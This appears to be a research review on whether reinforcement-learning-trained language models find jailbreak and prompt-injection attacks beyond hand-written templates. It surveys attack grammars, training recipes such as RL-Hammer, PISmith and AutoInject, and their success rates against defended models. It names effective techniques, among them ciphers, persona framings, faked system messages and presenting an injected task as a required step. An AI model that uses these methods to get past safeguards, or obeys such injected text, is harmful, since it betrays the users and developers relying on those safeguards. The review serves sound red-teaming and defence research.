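# Can language models trained to red-team find attacks beyond hand-written templates?

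## What would count as an attack beyond a hand-written template?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually a piece of text, and the failure is some behaviour the developer tried to train out, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or forwarding a user's private mail to a stranger. People wrote the first such attacks by hand, often as templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the harmful request. Developers now also train language models to write attacks. This offers more than speed only if the trained models find attacks that no fixed set of templates could have produced, so judging it requires a definition of "beyond a template".

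In automated red-teaming, an attacker writes the attack, a target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model as the attacker. Their motivating example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to a "critical oversight" about that one. Perez and colleagues argued that hand-written tests and templates leave such gaps because they depend on what people think of. They sampled half a million questions from a language model not specially trained as an attacker and put them to a large chatbot. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

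That percentage is an attack success rate (ASR), the standard score in the field. Some papers divide successes by all attempts, while others count a test case as a success if any attempt on it succeeds, so two ASRs may not be comparable. The score also depends on the judge. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested two sets of judging instructions on 1,100 prompts and responses that people had already labelled. People agreed with about 66% of the judges' "harmful" verdicts under the first set and about 91% under the second. The first set had led the judges to mistake discussing a harmful topic for helping with it.

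Attacks come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse because of its safety training. A prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes it follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out that jailbreaks are defined by what the attacker wants and injections by how the attack works, so an attack can be both or only one. Making a translation tool write computer code, for example, is an injection that breaks no safety rule. A manipulative request for dangerous information, sent to a model with no application around it, is only a jailbreak because there is no instruction to override. Both kinds use the same tricks, such as personas and encodings, so evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

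### From templates to an attack grammar

Templates are still in serious use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from bug-bounty submissions, government red teams and the academic literature. Nineteen hide the request and the answer in a cipher, and the rest rely on devices such as roleplay. All 28 use a mechanical transformation to insert the request, so no language model is needed to build the attack.

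Some of the 28 combine several devices, as human attackers tend to do. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the techniques people used in a jailbreaking challenge and gave most conversations more than one label. Roleplay appeared 331 times as a component of a combined attack. Because attacks share parts, testers can list the parts separately and write rules for combining them. A fixed set of parts and rules like this is called an attack grammar, and it determines every attack that the grammar can produce.

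A large current set of attack templates comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, 17 transformations of the text or its medium, and 6 follow-up messages. An attack combines one core strategy with any set of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team adapted most blocks from public sources and rewrote them because they expected providers to patch the exact wording of widely shared prompts while the underlying mechanism kept working.

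The case that shows most clearly what a grammar can and cannot exclude is h4rm3l, a small programming language for jailbreaks that Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, built at Stanford. Each primitive in it is a function that takes a string and returns a string. One converts the text to Base64, a standard encoding; another translates it into Zulu; others drop random characters, forbid the target to refuse, or wrap the request in a persona. The main experiments used 33 of them. The composition rule is simply that the output of one primitive becomes the input of the next, so a whole attack *p* is itself a function from a request to a prompt. Its success rate is

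ASR(*p*) = E[*H*(*x*, LM(*p*(*x*)))],

where *x* is a harmful request drawn at random from a test set, LM(*p*(*x*)) is the target's response to the transformed request, and *H* is 1 if the judge calls that response harmful and 0 otherwise.

h4rm3l used an existing language model to write attacks, without training it for the task. In each round, the system showed the model 15 example attacks and asked for 20 new ones, then scored every valid proposal on five harmful requests. It added proposals that beat the example pool's average score to the pool. The best of three methods for choosing the examples gave each one a random weight centred on its attack success rate. The spread of these weights shrank over the rounds, so weak examples got a chance early and strong ones dominated later.

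The search produced 15,891 attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated attack success rate of at least 40%. That count is rough, because a rate estimated from five requests can take only six values. On a separate test of 50 requests, the best attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-4o and 90% against Llama-3-70B. Against each of six target models, the best synthesized attack beat the best of the 22 starting examples by between 10 and 50 percentage points. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 78% of a validation sample, and the target models date from 2024. Even so, the gains over the starting examples are large enough to show that recombining known parts can beat the known attacks.

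Suppose a tester writes six framings (a novel, an exam, a historical archive, a safety audit, a customer-service script, a museum label), five disguises (a foreign language, a letter code, deliberate misspellings, a table, text cut into pieces) and four closing instructions (a required opening phrase, a required format, a minimum length, a ban on refusing). Combining one of each gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 attacks from 15 building blocks. If the tester instead applies exactly *k* disguises in sequence, each to the output of the last, there are 24 × 5ᵏ recipes: 600 for two disguises, 3,000 for three, and more than 234 million for ten. With no limit on *k*, the same 15 blocks give infinitely many recipes.

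Many of the longer recipes would be useless. Timm and colleagues allow only one transformation per attack because chaining them tends to produce prompts the target cannot parse. Even so, the example shows why a large number of distinct attacks is poor evidence that an attacker has gone beyond a grammar.

A high success rate is also poor evidence that an attack goes beyond a template. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 attacks at random from their grammar and had one experienced red-teamer specify another 500 from the same building blocks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in some domain, such as chemistry or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's. The two sets had similar patterns of success across ten pairs of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the team concluded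 that the expert had made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search already exposed. A trained attacker could beat random templates by the same margin using only the building blocks in the grammar.

### Four grades of novelty

Damianakis and Psounis separate an attack's request, meaning what the attacker wants done, from its construction, meaning how the text gets the model to do it. This gives four grades of newness, because an attack can have a new request, or its construction can have new wording, a new arrangement of parts, or new parts.

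| Grade | What changes | Example, starting from the 120 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a known attack | The words; the blocks and their arrangement stay | The novel framing with a different plot |
| New combination of known blocks | The arrangement | An exam set inside the novel, where the rule allowed one framing |
| New block | The parts | A false deadline, which is none of the 15 blocks |
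| New goal for a known attack | The request | One of the 120 used to extract an application's hidden instructions |

An attack can be new in both its goal and its construction. The grades also don't measure danger, because a plain rewording that gets past a deployed filter may do more harm than a new block that works once in a thousand tries.

*AUTORISE* shows why sorting real attacks into these grades takes some care. In it, a coding agent repeatedly edited an attack program that began with nine known techniques, and kept each edit that raised a combined score for success, diversity, novelty and breadth. One experiment, with GPT-4.1 as the only target, compared three versions of the agent. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add new templates, and the third could rewrite the whole program. Over the last 13 of 30 rounds, their attacks succeeded on average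 46%, 64% and 79% of the time. Gautam and colleagues read this as evidence that searching over programs reaches attacks that templates cannot. But the best single rounds of the second and third versions were nearly equal, at 83% and 85%, so the freedom to rewrite the program seems to have helped the agent keep finding successful attacks more than it raised the peak success rate.

The third arm's inventions included eight programmatic prompt builders, in forms such as an incident debrief, sworn testimony and a procurement request. According to the paper, each combines two or more of the nine starting techniques. The builders are therefore new combinations, and they also contain new blocks if "sworn testimony" counts as a framing of its own.

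A second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, is harder to classify. The starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2%, and two techniques added later produced 97% of the successes. One teaches the target a random substitution cipher through examples, and the other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. The starting list already contained the closely related "encoding tricks" and "few-shot poisoning", and the agent's standing instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking frontier models. Whether the two additions count as new blocks depends on whether the baseline is the agent's starting program, its instructions or the published literature.

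### How coarsely to draw the grammar

An attack's grade can also depend on how detailed the baseline is. Doumbouya and colleagues report that their system produced attacks using Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13 (a simple letter rotation), none of which was among the starting examples, though Base64 was. Morse code counts as a new block if the grammar lists "Base64" as a block. But if the listed block is "encode the text", Morse code is only a new setting for it, which is hardly more than a new wording.

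Damianakis and Psounis sort prompt injections into six classes, according to which part of the text the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response. They divide these classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Almost nothing is new at the class level. They reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. In their scheme, gradual escalation over several turns, which people often propose as new, is a known form of persuasion spread over time, and a long run of planted examples is a set of fabricated conversation turns. New sub-techniques will probably appear as attackers adapt.

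The taxonomy admits a seventh class only if it works through a mechanism that none of the six covers, cannot be expressed as a technique within one of them, recurs in at least three independent sources or incidents, and requires a different kind of defence. A trained attacker's one-off discovery would fail the recurrence condition, however original it was. These conditions are sensible for keeping the taxonomy stable, but they mean that fitting an existing class is weak evidence against novelty.

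With finer categories, careful readers will also disagree more often about whether one is new. When Damianakis labelled 300 attacks by hand, the automatic labels matched his at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the narrower techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A grammar can also fail by admitting everything. Two of h4rm3l's 33 primitives are generic. The first adds any text before and after the request, so it covers every attack that contains the request word for word, including attacks nobody has thought of. The second runs any Python function on the request, which covers the rest. Doumbouya and colleagues state that their language includes all string transformations, and hence every attack that works through the prompt alone. If we used all of h4rm3l as the grammar, no trained attacker could produce text outside it, and the answer to this report's question would trivially be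 no.

Their own ablation shows why that answer is useless. They restricted the search to the two generic primitives, which can in principle express every attack that the other 31 can. Against GPT-4o, the 20 best attacks then averaged less than 70% success even after 80 rounds, while the same search with the full set passed 80% by the tenth. A search may not find an attack even if its grammar can express it. Damianakis and Psounis note that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. A free-text slot of that length can hold nearly every short attack ever written, but that doesn't help a tester find one.

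Researchers can meaningfully claim that an attack lies outside a grammar only if they fix the list of blocks before the attacker runs, specify how fine the blocks are, and close the free-text slots or restrict what may fill them.

### Why testers care

A target can resist every template on a list and still fail against an attack that isn't on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The model's reported ASR was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where software agents encounter planted text during office-like tasks. An automated search that adapted to the defence raised the ASR to 96% in the same setting. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap: defences with low ASRs on fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% on adaptive ones. The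 adaptive attacks were tested on 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420, so part of the gap may reflect the selection. For jailbreaks, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that guards that nearly stop a fixed attack still let through about one episode in three once the attacker adapts.

Fixed lists also cover the known blocks unevenly. Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks used in many defence evaluations cover only two to four of their six classes. Of the attacks people submitted to a public competition with live defences, 69% used some form of obfuscation, compared with 5% of benchmark templates. Obfuscation is an old technique, but a defence can look strong because its testers rarely tried it.

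None of this shows that the successful attacks were fundamentally new. In most attempts, the trained attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat its targets by impersonating system-level messages. Damianakis and Psounis would classify this as faking the apparent source of a text, which 94% of AgentDojo's own templates already do. The target had already been exposed to this class of attack, but a different example of it succeeded.

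Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but warn that this does not guarantee security. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. In a grammar of 100 million attacks, that rate would leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks undiscovered, not counting attacks outside the grammar. The team also excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses, because of the cost.

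A tester can use the grade of a discovery to decide what to repair. If a new wording succeeds, the tests need more paraphrases of what they already contain. If a new combination of existing blocks succeeds, they need a larger or better-chosen sample from the same grammar. If the attack uses a new block, the tester needs to add it to the list, and the defence may need a mechanism it lacks. If the attack has a new goal, the set of harmful requests was too narrow. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests distinguishing these cases by keeping the attacker's goal fixed and changing one component at a time, so that the tester can see which change made the attack succeed.

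## How does reinforcement learning train a model to write attacks?

Perez and colleagues showed that a language model can write attacks without special training. Generating more attacks from such a model doesn't change the proportion that are good. Reinforcement learning changes that proportion. The attacker model writes some attacks, a reward model scores them, and an update to the attacker's weights makes text like the high-scoring attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues also tried this in 2022, and the basic loop has changed little since. The update can only reinforce attacks that the attacker has written, so the results depend heavily on which attacks it writes during training.

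### One training step

Two systems for training prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, have public recipes, and *PIPETTE* (November 2026) still described them as the state of the art. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) presented the simpler one, RL-Hammer, in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and took the attack goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents that use tools. They used 310 goals for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test.

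Each training step begins with eight goals, such as getting a home assistant to unlock the front door. The attacker writes eight candidate injections for each goal. Its prompt includes an instruction to restate the goal as a prompt for an agent, and a suggestion to add a prefix and suffix that encourage the agent to act. The training program puts each injection into the output of a tool, and the target model reads that output and responds. The reward is 1 if a string-matching check finds the intended action with the correct parameters, and 0 otherwise. An optimiser uses all 64 rewards to adjust the attacker's weights, while the target's weights stay fixed.

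The reward model here is only a few lines of code. PISmith's question-answering experiments needed a judge model to decide whether an attack had succeeded, meaning that the written reply followed the injected instruction. Neither system requires access to the target's weights, so both can attack commercial models through their ordinary interface.

Wen and colleagues gave a successful attack a reward of 1 only if the attacker had enclosed it in special markers. Without this rule, the attacks grew very long and repetitive. A separate small reward for correct formatting made things worse, because the attacker quickly learned the format but its attack success stayed low.

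OpenAI runs a much larger version of the loop. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting one, and the same training run updates the target to resist attacks.

### From scores to weights

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training objective as

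maximise E[*R*(*y*) − β *D*(π ‖ π₀)],

where the attacker π writes an attack, *y* is the target's response to it, and *R*(*y*) is the reward. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's output distribution moves away from that of the reference model π₀. RL-Hammer sets β to zero, leaving only the average reward.

The optimiser can't calculate this average over all possible attacks, so it estimates from samples which way to move the weights. Most recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each attack with the others written for the same goal. If the rewards in a group are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage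 of attack *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / standard deviation(*r*).

The update raises the probability of every token in an attack if the attack's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. All tokens in an attack share the same advantage, so training needs many attacks with different wordings to separate the useful phrases from the padding. GRPO's objective also stops improving once an update has moved a token's probability past a set limit (about 20% in PISmith), although small changes to dozens of tokens can still make a whole attack many times more likely.

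With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many attacks in the group succeed. For a group of eight they are:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In plain GRPO, a success has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). A lone success among eight attempts therefore has an advantage of √7, so GRPO already favours rare successes.

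When all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, even if one of the attacks nearly worked. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for any group with identical rewards, including one where every attack succeeds. If the objective has a KL penalty, that term can still move the weights, but only back towards the reference model.

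Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack on a goal succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *k* attacks is informative with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ − *s*ᵏ.

The chance that a group of eight attacks includes both successes and failures is 99% when half of all attacks succeed, 7.7% when one in a hundred does, and 0.08% when one in ten thousand does. Against a well-defended target, nearly all the computation may go into groups from which the attacker learns nothing.

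### The exploration limit

RL-Hammer's 40 passes over its 310 training goals take about 1,550 steps. At 64 attacks per step, 1,500 steps give 96,000 samples. Suppose that a strategy has the same probability of appearing in every sample, and that training does nothing to change it. Its chances over the whole run are then:

| Probability per sample | Expected appearances | Chance of appearing at all |
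|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.6 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.096 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0096 | 1% |

These probabilities are for strategies, not exact texts. Any particular 50-token injection is extremely unlikely, but thousands of wordings may use the same strategy, and the strategy's probability is the sum of their probabilities.

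The table's figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, they count how often a strategy appears, and a strategy that appears ten times but works on one attempt in five produces only two successes. Second, they pool all the goals. A strategy that works for just one of the 310 goals has only 40 × 8 = 320 chances to appear in the run. If it appears in 1 in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it appears at all is about 3%.

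A strategy's expected number of appearances grows only in proportion to the number of samples. A developer would need 100 million samples to expect ten appearances of a strategy with probability 1 in 10 million, which is more than a thousand times as many as in RL-Hammer's run. Developers can also distribute the samples better. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed eight tries per question is more than easy questions need, while hard ones may get no successes. Moving tries to the hard goals could help find a strategy that is slightly too rare to be sampled, but it won't make up for a thousandfold shortage of samples.

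No strategy is strictly impossible for a language model, because it normally gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability (*The Invisible Leash*, 2025). The number of samples limits which strategies the model is likely to produce, but this limit assumes that a strategy's probability stays constant, and training is meant to change that probability.

### How a rare strategy can become common

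If a model initially tries a strategy in 1 of every 10,000 samples, and the strategy always works, it will first appear after about 156 steps on average at 64 samples per step. If each rewarded appearance doubles the strategy's probability, the next wait is about 78 steps and the one after that 39, so the strategy becomes common after roughly 300 steps. A strategy that starts at 1 in 10 million would take about 156,000 steps on average to appear once, which is a hundred times the length of the run.

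Training can find a rare attack sooner if partial versions of it sometimes succeed. Suppose an attack has two independent parts, one that appears in 1 sample in 1,000 and another that appears in 1 in 10,000. Both appear together in only 1 sample in 10 million, so a run of about 96,000 samples probably won't contain the full attack. But the more common part will appear about 96 times in that run, and if it sometimes works alone, training can reinforce it until nearly every attack contains it. The full attack then appears in about 1 sample in 10,000, so another run of the same length should contain it about ten times.

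This works only if every stage improves the score. If the common part never succeeds alone, the update does not favour it. If it always succeeds, every attack in the group earns the same reward, so the update does not favour adding the other part. A target that is too easy can therefore stop the attacker from improving, just as one that is too hard can.

Training can also reinforce a method that only sometimes works. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, that a poor starting model can settle permanently on an inferior method that sometimes reaches the right answer. Each lucky success makes that method more likely to be used again. An attack-writing model could get stuck on a crude trick in the same way.

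Research on reasoning models suggests that a model can learn to solve problems it fails at first. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed on all eight of its first tries. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Repeated sampling alone would have solved some of these, since eight tries are few. The training method also worked without an answer key, whereas an attacker trained with a success-or-failure reward learns nothing from a goal until an attack works.

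Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved at the start. Plain training failed, and so did three methods intended to help: two that scored intermediate steps and one that encouraged varied answers. The model learned the task when the team made half the training set easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, without changing the algorithm.

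Only some kinds of easy examples helped the model on the large graph. Graphs with only two branches taught it to check two branches and stop, and graphs with branches of two nodes taught it to look up the answer without searching, so neither kind helped. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that suitable easy examples teach reusable sequences of actions, so the model searches among a few skills instead of a vast number of token sequences. Their evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, but the same pattern appears when researchers make the target easier to attack.

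### An easy target and a robust one together

Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed near zero against models with defences. Wen and colleagues first tried training the attacker against Llama and then against GPT-4o, which was harder to attack. This failed because by the end of the first stage the attacker had settled on patterns that didn't work on GPT-4o, so the second stage still produced almost no reward.

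The training curves suggested a better approach. Midway through training on the easy model, some attacks also worked on a robust one, but nothing in the reward favoured these over attacks that worked only on the easy model. Wen and colleagues therefore sent every attack to both targets and used a soft reward:

- 1 if the attack succeeds on both targets
- α if it succeeds only on the robust target
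- 1 − α if it succeeds only on the easy target
- 0 if it fails on both

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and in a group of eight attacks, five fail on both targets, two succeed only on the easy one, and one succeeds on both. Each failed attack has an advantage of −0.71, each attack that beats only the easy target has +0.71, and the one that beats both has +2.12. The update therefore reinforces the attack that beats both targets three times as strongly as one that beats only the easy target. If no attack in the group beats the robust target, the update still favours those that beat the easy one, so the attacker keeps learning.

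On the 100 test goals, neither the untrained attacker nor one trained on the easy model alone ever succeeded against GPT-4o. Training on both models jointly raised the success rate to 98%. Training on the easy model alone worked better against some defended models. It reached 43% against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 98% for joint training. In a separate comparison, an attacker trained only on a robust target earned almost no reward over 500 steps, while a jointly trained one eventually scored highly on both targets. Replacing the soft reward with a hard one made training much slower and the final attacks weaker.

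These results show that easy targets can supply the missing reward signal if some attacks work on both models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that AutoInject, another trained attacker, makes the reward less sparse by comparing attacks with one another.

### More weight for rare successes

PISmith uses a single target and changes how the attacker learns from it. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that a failed attack shows only that one approach didn't work, while a success exposes a specific weakness. In plain GRPO the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pushes away from the many failures are together as large as the push towards the few successes. PISmith breaks this balance by multiplying the advantage of each success by

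γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − *m*) / 0.5,

where *m* is the share of attacks in the group that succeed. The multiplier approaches 5 when successes are very rare and falls to 1 when half the attacks succeed, after which it stays at 1. Failures keep their original advantages.

PISmith samples 15 attacks per goal. If only one succeeds, its ordinary advantage is √14, or about 3.7, which a multiplier of about 4.5 raises to 16.7. The advantages of the 14 failures still total −3.7. PISmith also replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which is strongest when rewards are low. This bonus keeps the attacks varied enough for rare successes to occur.

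The attacker was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and the target was the smaller Meta-SecAlign. Training used 100 question-answering examples and 15,000 queries to the target. Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not trained on, and switched off each component in turn:

| Version | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Advantage weighting, no entropy bonus | 9% |
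| Entropy bonus, no advantage weighting | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The weighting added only 4 points to plain GRPO but 30 points once the entropy bonus was in place. This is expected, since the weighting multiplies successes and can't help until some attacks succeed. The 5% baseline also kept the KL penalty, so its gap to the full system isn't due only to the two added components. RL-Hammer averaged 48% on the same benchmarks and needed about twice as many training queries because it attacked two targets.

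The ablation is weaker evidence that the attacker can discover strategies, because its prompt already contained a human-written one, which was to present the injected task as a new official step in completing the user's request. Every reinforcement-learning method in the comparison used the same prompt, so the comparison is fair, but it mostly measures how well each method learned to carry out that strategy.

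### When every first attempt fails

Both remedies eventually need some successes on the robust target, and against newer models they may get none. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith attackers directly against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the more robust Terra. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection test cases in shopping, software and daily-life tasks. Both methods ended with a 0% success rate against both models, even with ten attempts per case. RL-Hammer's easy target didn't help, presumably because the attacks that worked on it were too different from any that would work on GPT-5.6.

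Yin, Jin and colleagues trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets, using PISmith at every stage. After training against the older GPT-5-nano, the attacker made 1,800 attempts on Terra without success. Further training directly against Terra raised its success rate within ten attempts to only 1.6%. When they trained the attacker against Luna after GPT-5-nano and before Terra, 1.9% of its attempts succeeded at the start of the Terra stage. By the end of that stage, it succeeded within ten attempts on 45.0% of all test cases.

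A few early successes were enough for training to work. The 1.9% corresponds to about 34 successes in 1,800 attempts, all from only about 11 of the 180 training cases. The other cases had no successes to learn from at the start, but the same attacker weights are used for every case, so a strategy learned on a few can carry over to the rest.

The choice of first target mattered as much as having a first stage at all. An attacker trained first against GPT-5-nano eventually succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 87.5% of cases. One trained first against GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 1.4%, although it had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini. In the one case the paper examines closely, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly cancelled the user's task, which robust models learn to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the injected task as a required first step.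 Like training on the two-branch graphs, training against GPT-4o-mini seems to have rewarded a skill that was useless on the harder problem.

Like Timm and colleagues' random draws, the 1,800 failures on Terra don't rule out a small true success rate, here up to about 1 in 600 if the attempts were independent. But a developer who saw only the failed direct runs might have concluded that Terra was secure against trained attackers, when those runs failed because they lacked an intermediate target.

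## Do trained attackers succeed where hand-written templates fail?

When training works, the attacker usually beats the hand-written templates researchers compare it with, often by a wide margin. The main comparisons all involve prompt injection. The strength of this evidence depends on how many queries each method gets and which templates researchers choose.

### AutoInject against six templates

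*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presented AutoInject, which trains a separate attacker for each test case. The cases come from AgentDojo, and each pairs a user's task with one the attacker wants the agent to carry out. The attacker is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes a suffix of at most 30 tokens for a fixed injection text. It may query the target up to 260 times per case, and it stops early if a suffix gets the agent to do both tasks.

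AutoInject also uses GPT-4o mini to compare each suffix with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more effective. Eight failed suffixes can then receive different rewards, which gives GRPO something to learn from even when every suffix fails. The comparison starts with a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a successful attack and 0.3 for completing the user's task. Its weight falls to 0.1 in the second half of the budget.

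AgentDojo supplies six hand-written templates, which range from a bare statement of the attacker's task to a message that impersonates the user. Chen and colleagues compared these templates with AutoInject on 949 cases per model, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on only 144 banking cases because of the cost. They also ran a random search with the same reward and query budget as AutoInject but no training.

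| Target | Best template | All six templates, at most | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 66.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 50.8% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 39.6% |

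Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare AutoInject with the best template, counting only the cases where one method succeeded and the other failed. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a smaller sample, the probability was 3.1%.

On three of the models, AutoInject solved some cases that none of the six templates did. Beating the best single template isn't enough to show this, because a different template might have worked on each case. The "at most" column therefore gives the sum of the six templates' success rates, which they would reach together only if no two of them ever worked on the same case. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject's success rate is 13 percentage points higher than this sum, so at least 13% of the cases were ones that AutoInject solved and no template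 did. The same calculation gives at least 6% on GPT-5 nano and 22% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, the sum is higher than AutoInject's success rate, so the published figures don't show whether it solved any cases that all the templates missed.

Chen and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions. AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 difficult cases, while the best template succeeded in 1. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for AutoInject's rate runs from 11% to 39%.

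### RL-Hammer and PISmith against templates

AutoInject trains on the same cases it is scored on. RL-Hammer and PISmith each train one attacker and test it on unseen cases, so its attacks have to generalise. Wen and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with two hand-written prompts on the 100 test goals from InjecAgent. The default prompt states the goal, and the enhanced one adds an emphatic order to ignore all earlier instructions.

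| Target | Default prompt | Enhanced prompt | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 3% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reaches an attack success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their own figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. The gaps between RL-Hammer and hand-written templates are still far too large to be sampling error. The attacker used for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign result was trained only against the 8-billion-parameter version.

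InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the agent has two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. AgentDojo gives the agent every tool in the environment, and its templates are stronger. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 21% for a template that draws on knowledge of the agent's tools. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 26% and 12%. When Wen and colleagues presented the attacker's instruction as an ordinary user request, GPT-4o completed it 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, so RL-Hammer came fairly close to the highest possible score.

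In their main test, Yin, Geng and colleagues used PISmith to attack Meta-SecAlign-8B in 1,700 cases from 13 benchmarks of question answering, document retrieval and long texts. They compared it with a bare instruction and with a "combined" template, which joins three older tricks: escape characters, an order to ignore the context, and a false claim that the user's task is already complete. The average success rate was 4% for the bare instruction, 7% for the combined template and 87% for PISmith. The combined template did best on a news-summarisation benchmark, where it reached 37% and PISmith reached 86%. On one benchmark that allows only a short answer, neither hand-written attack worked, while PISmith succeeded in 61% of attempts.

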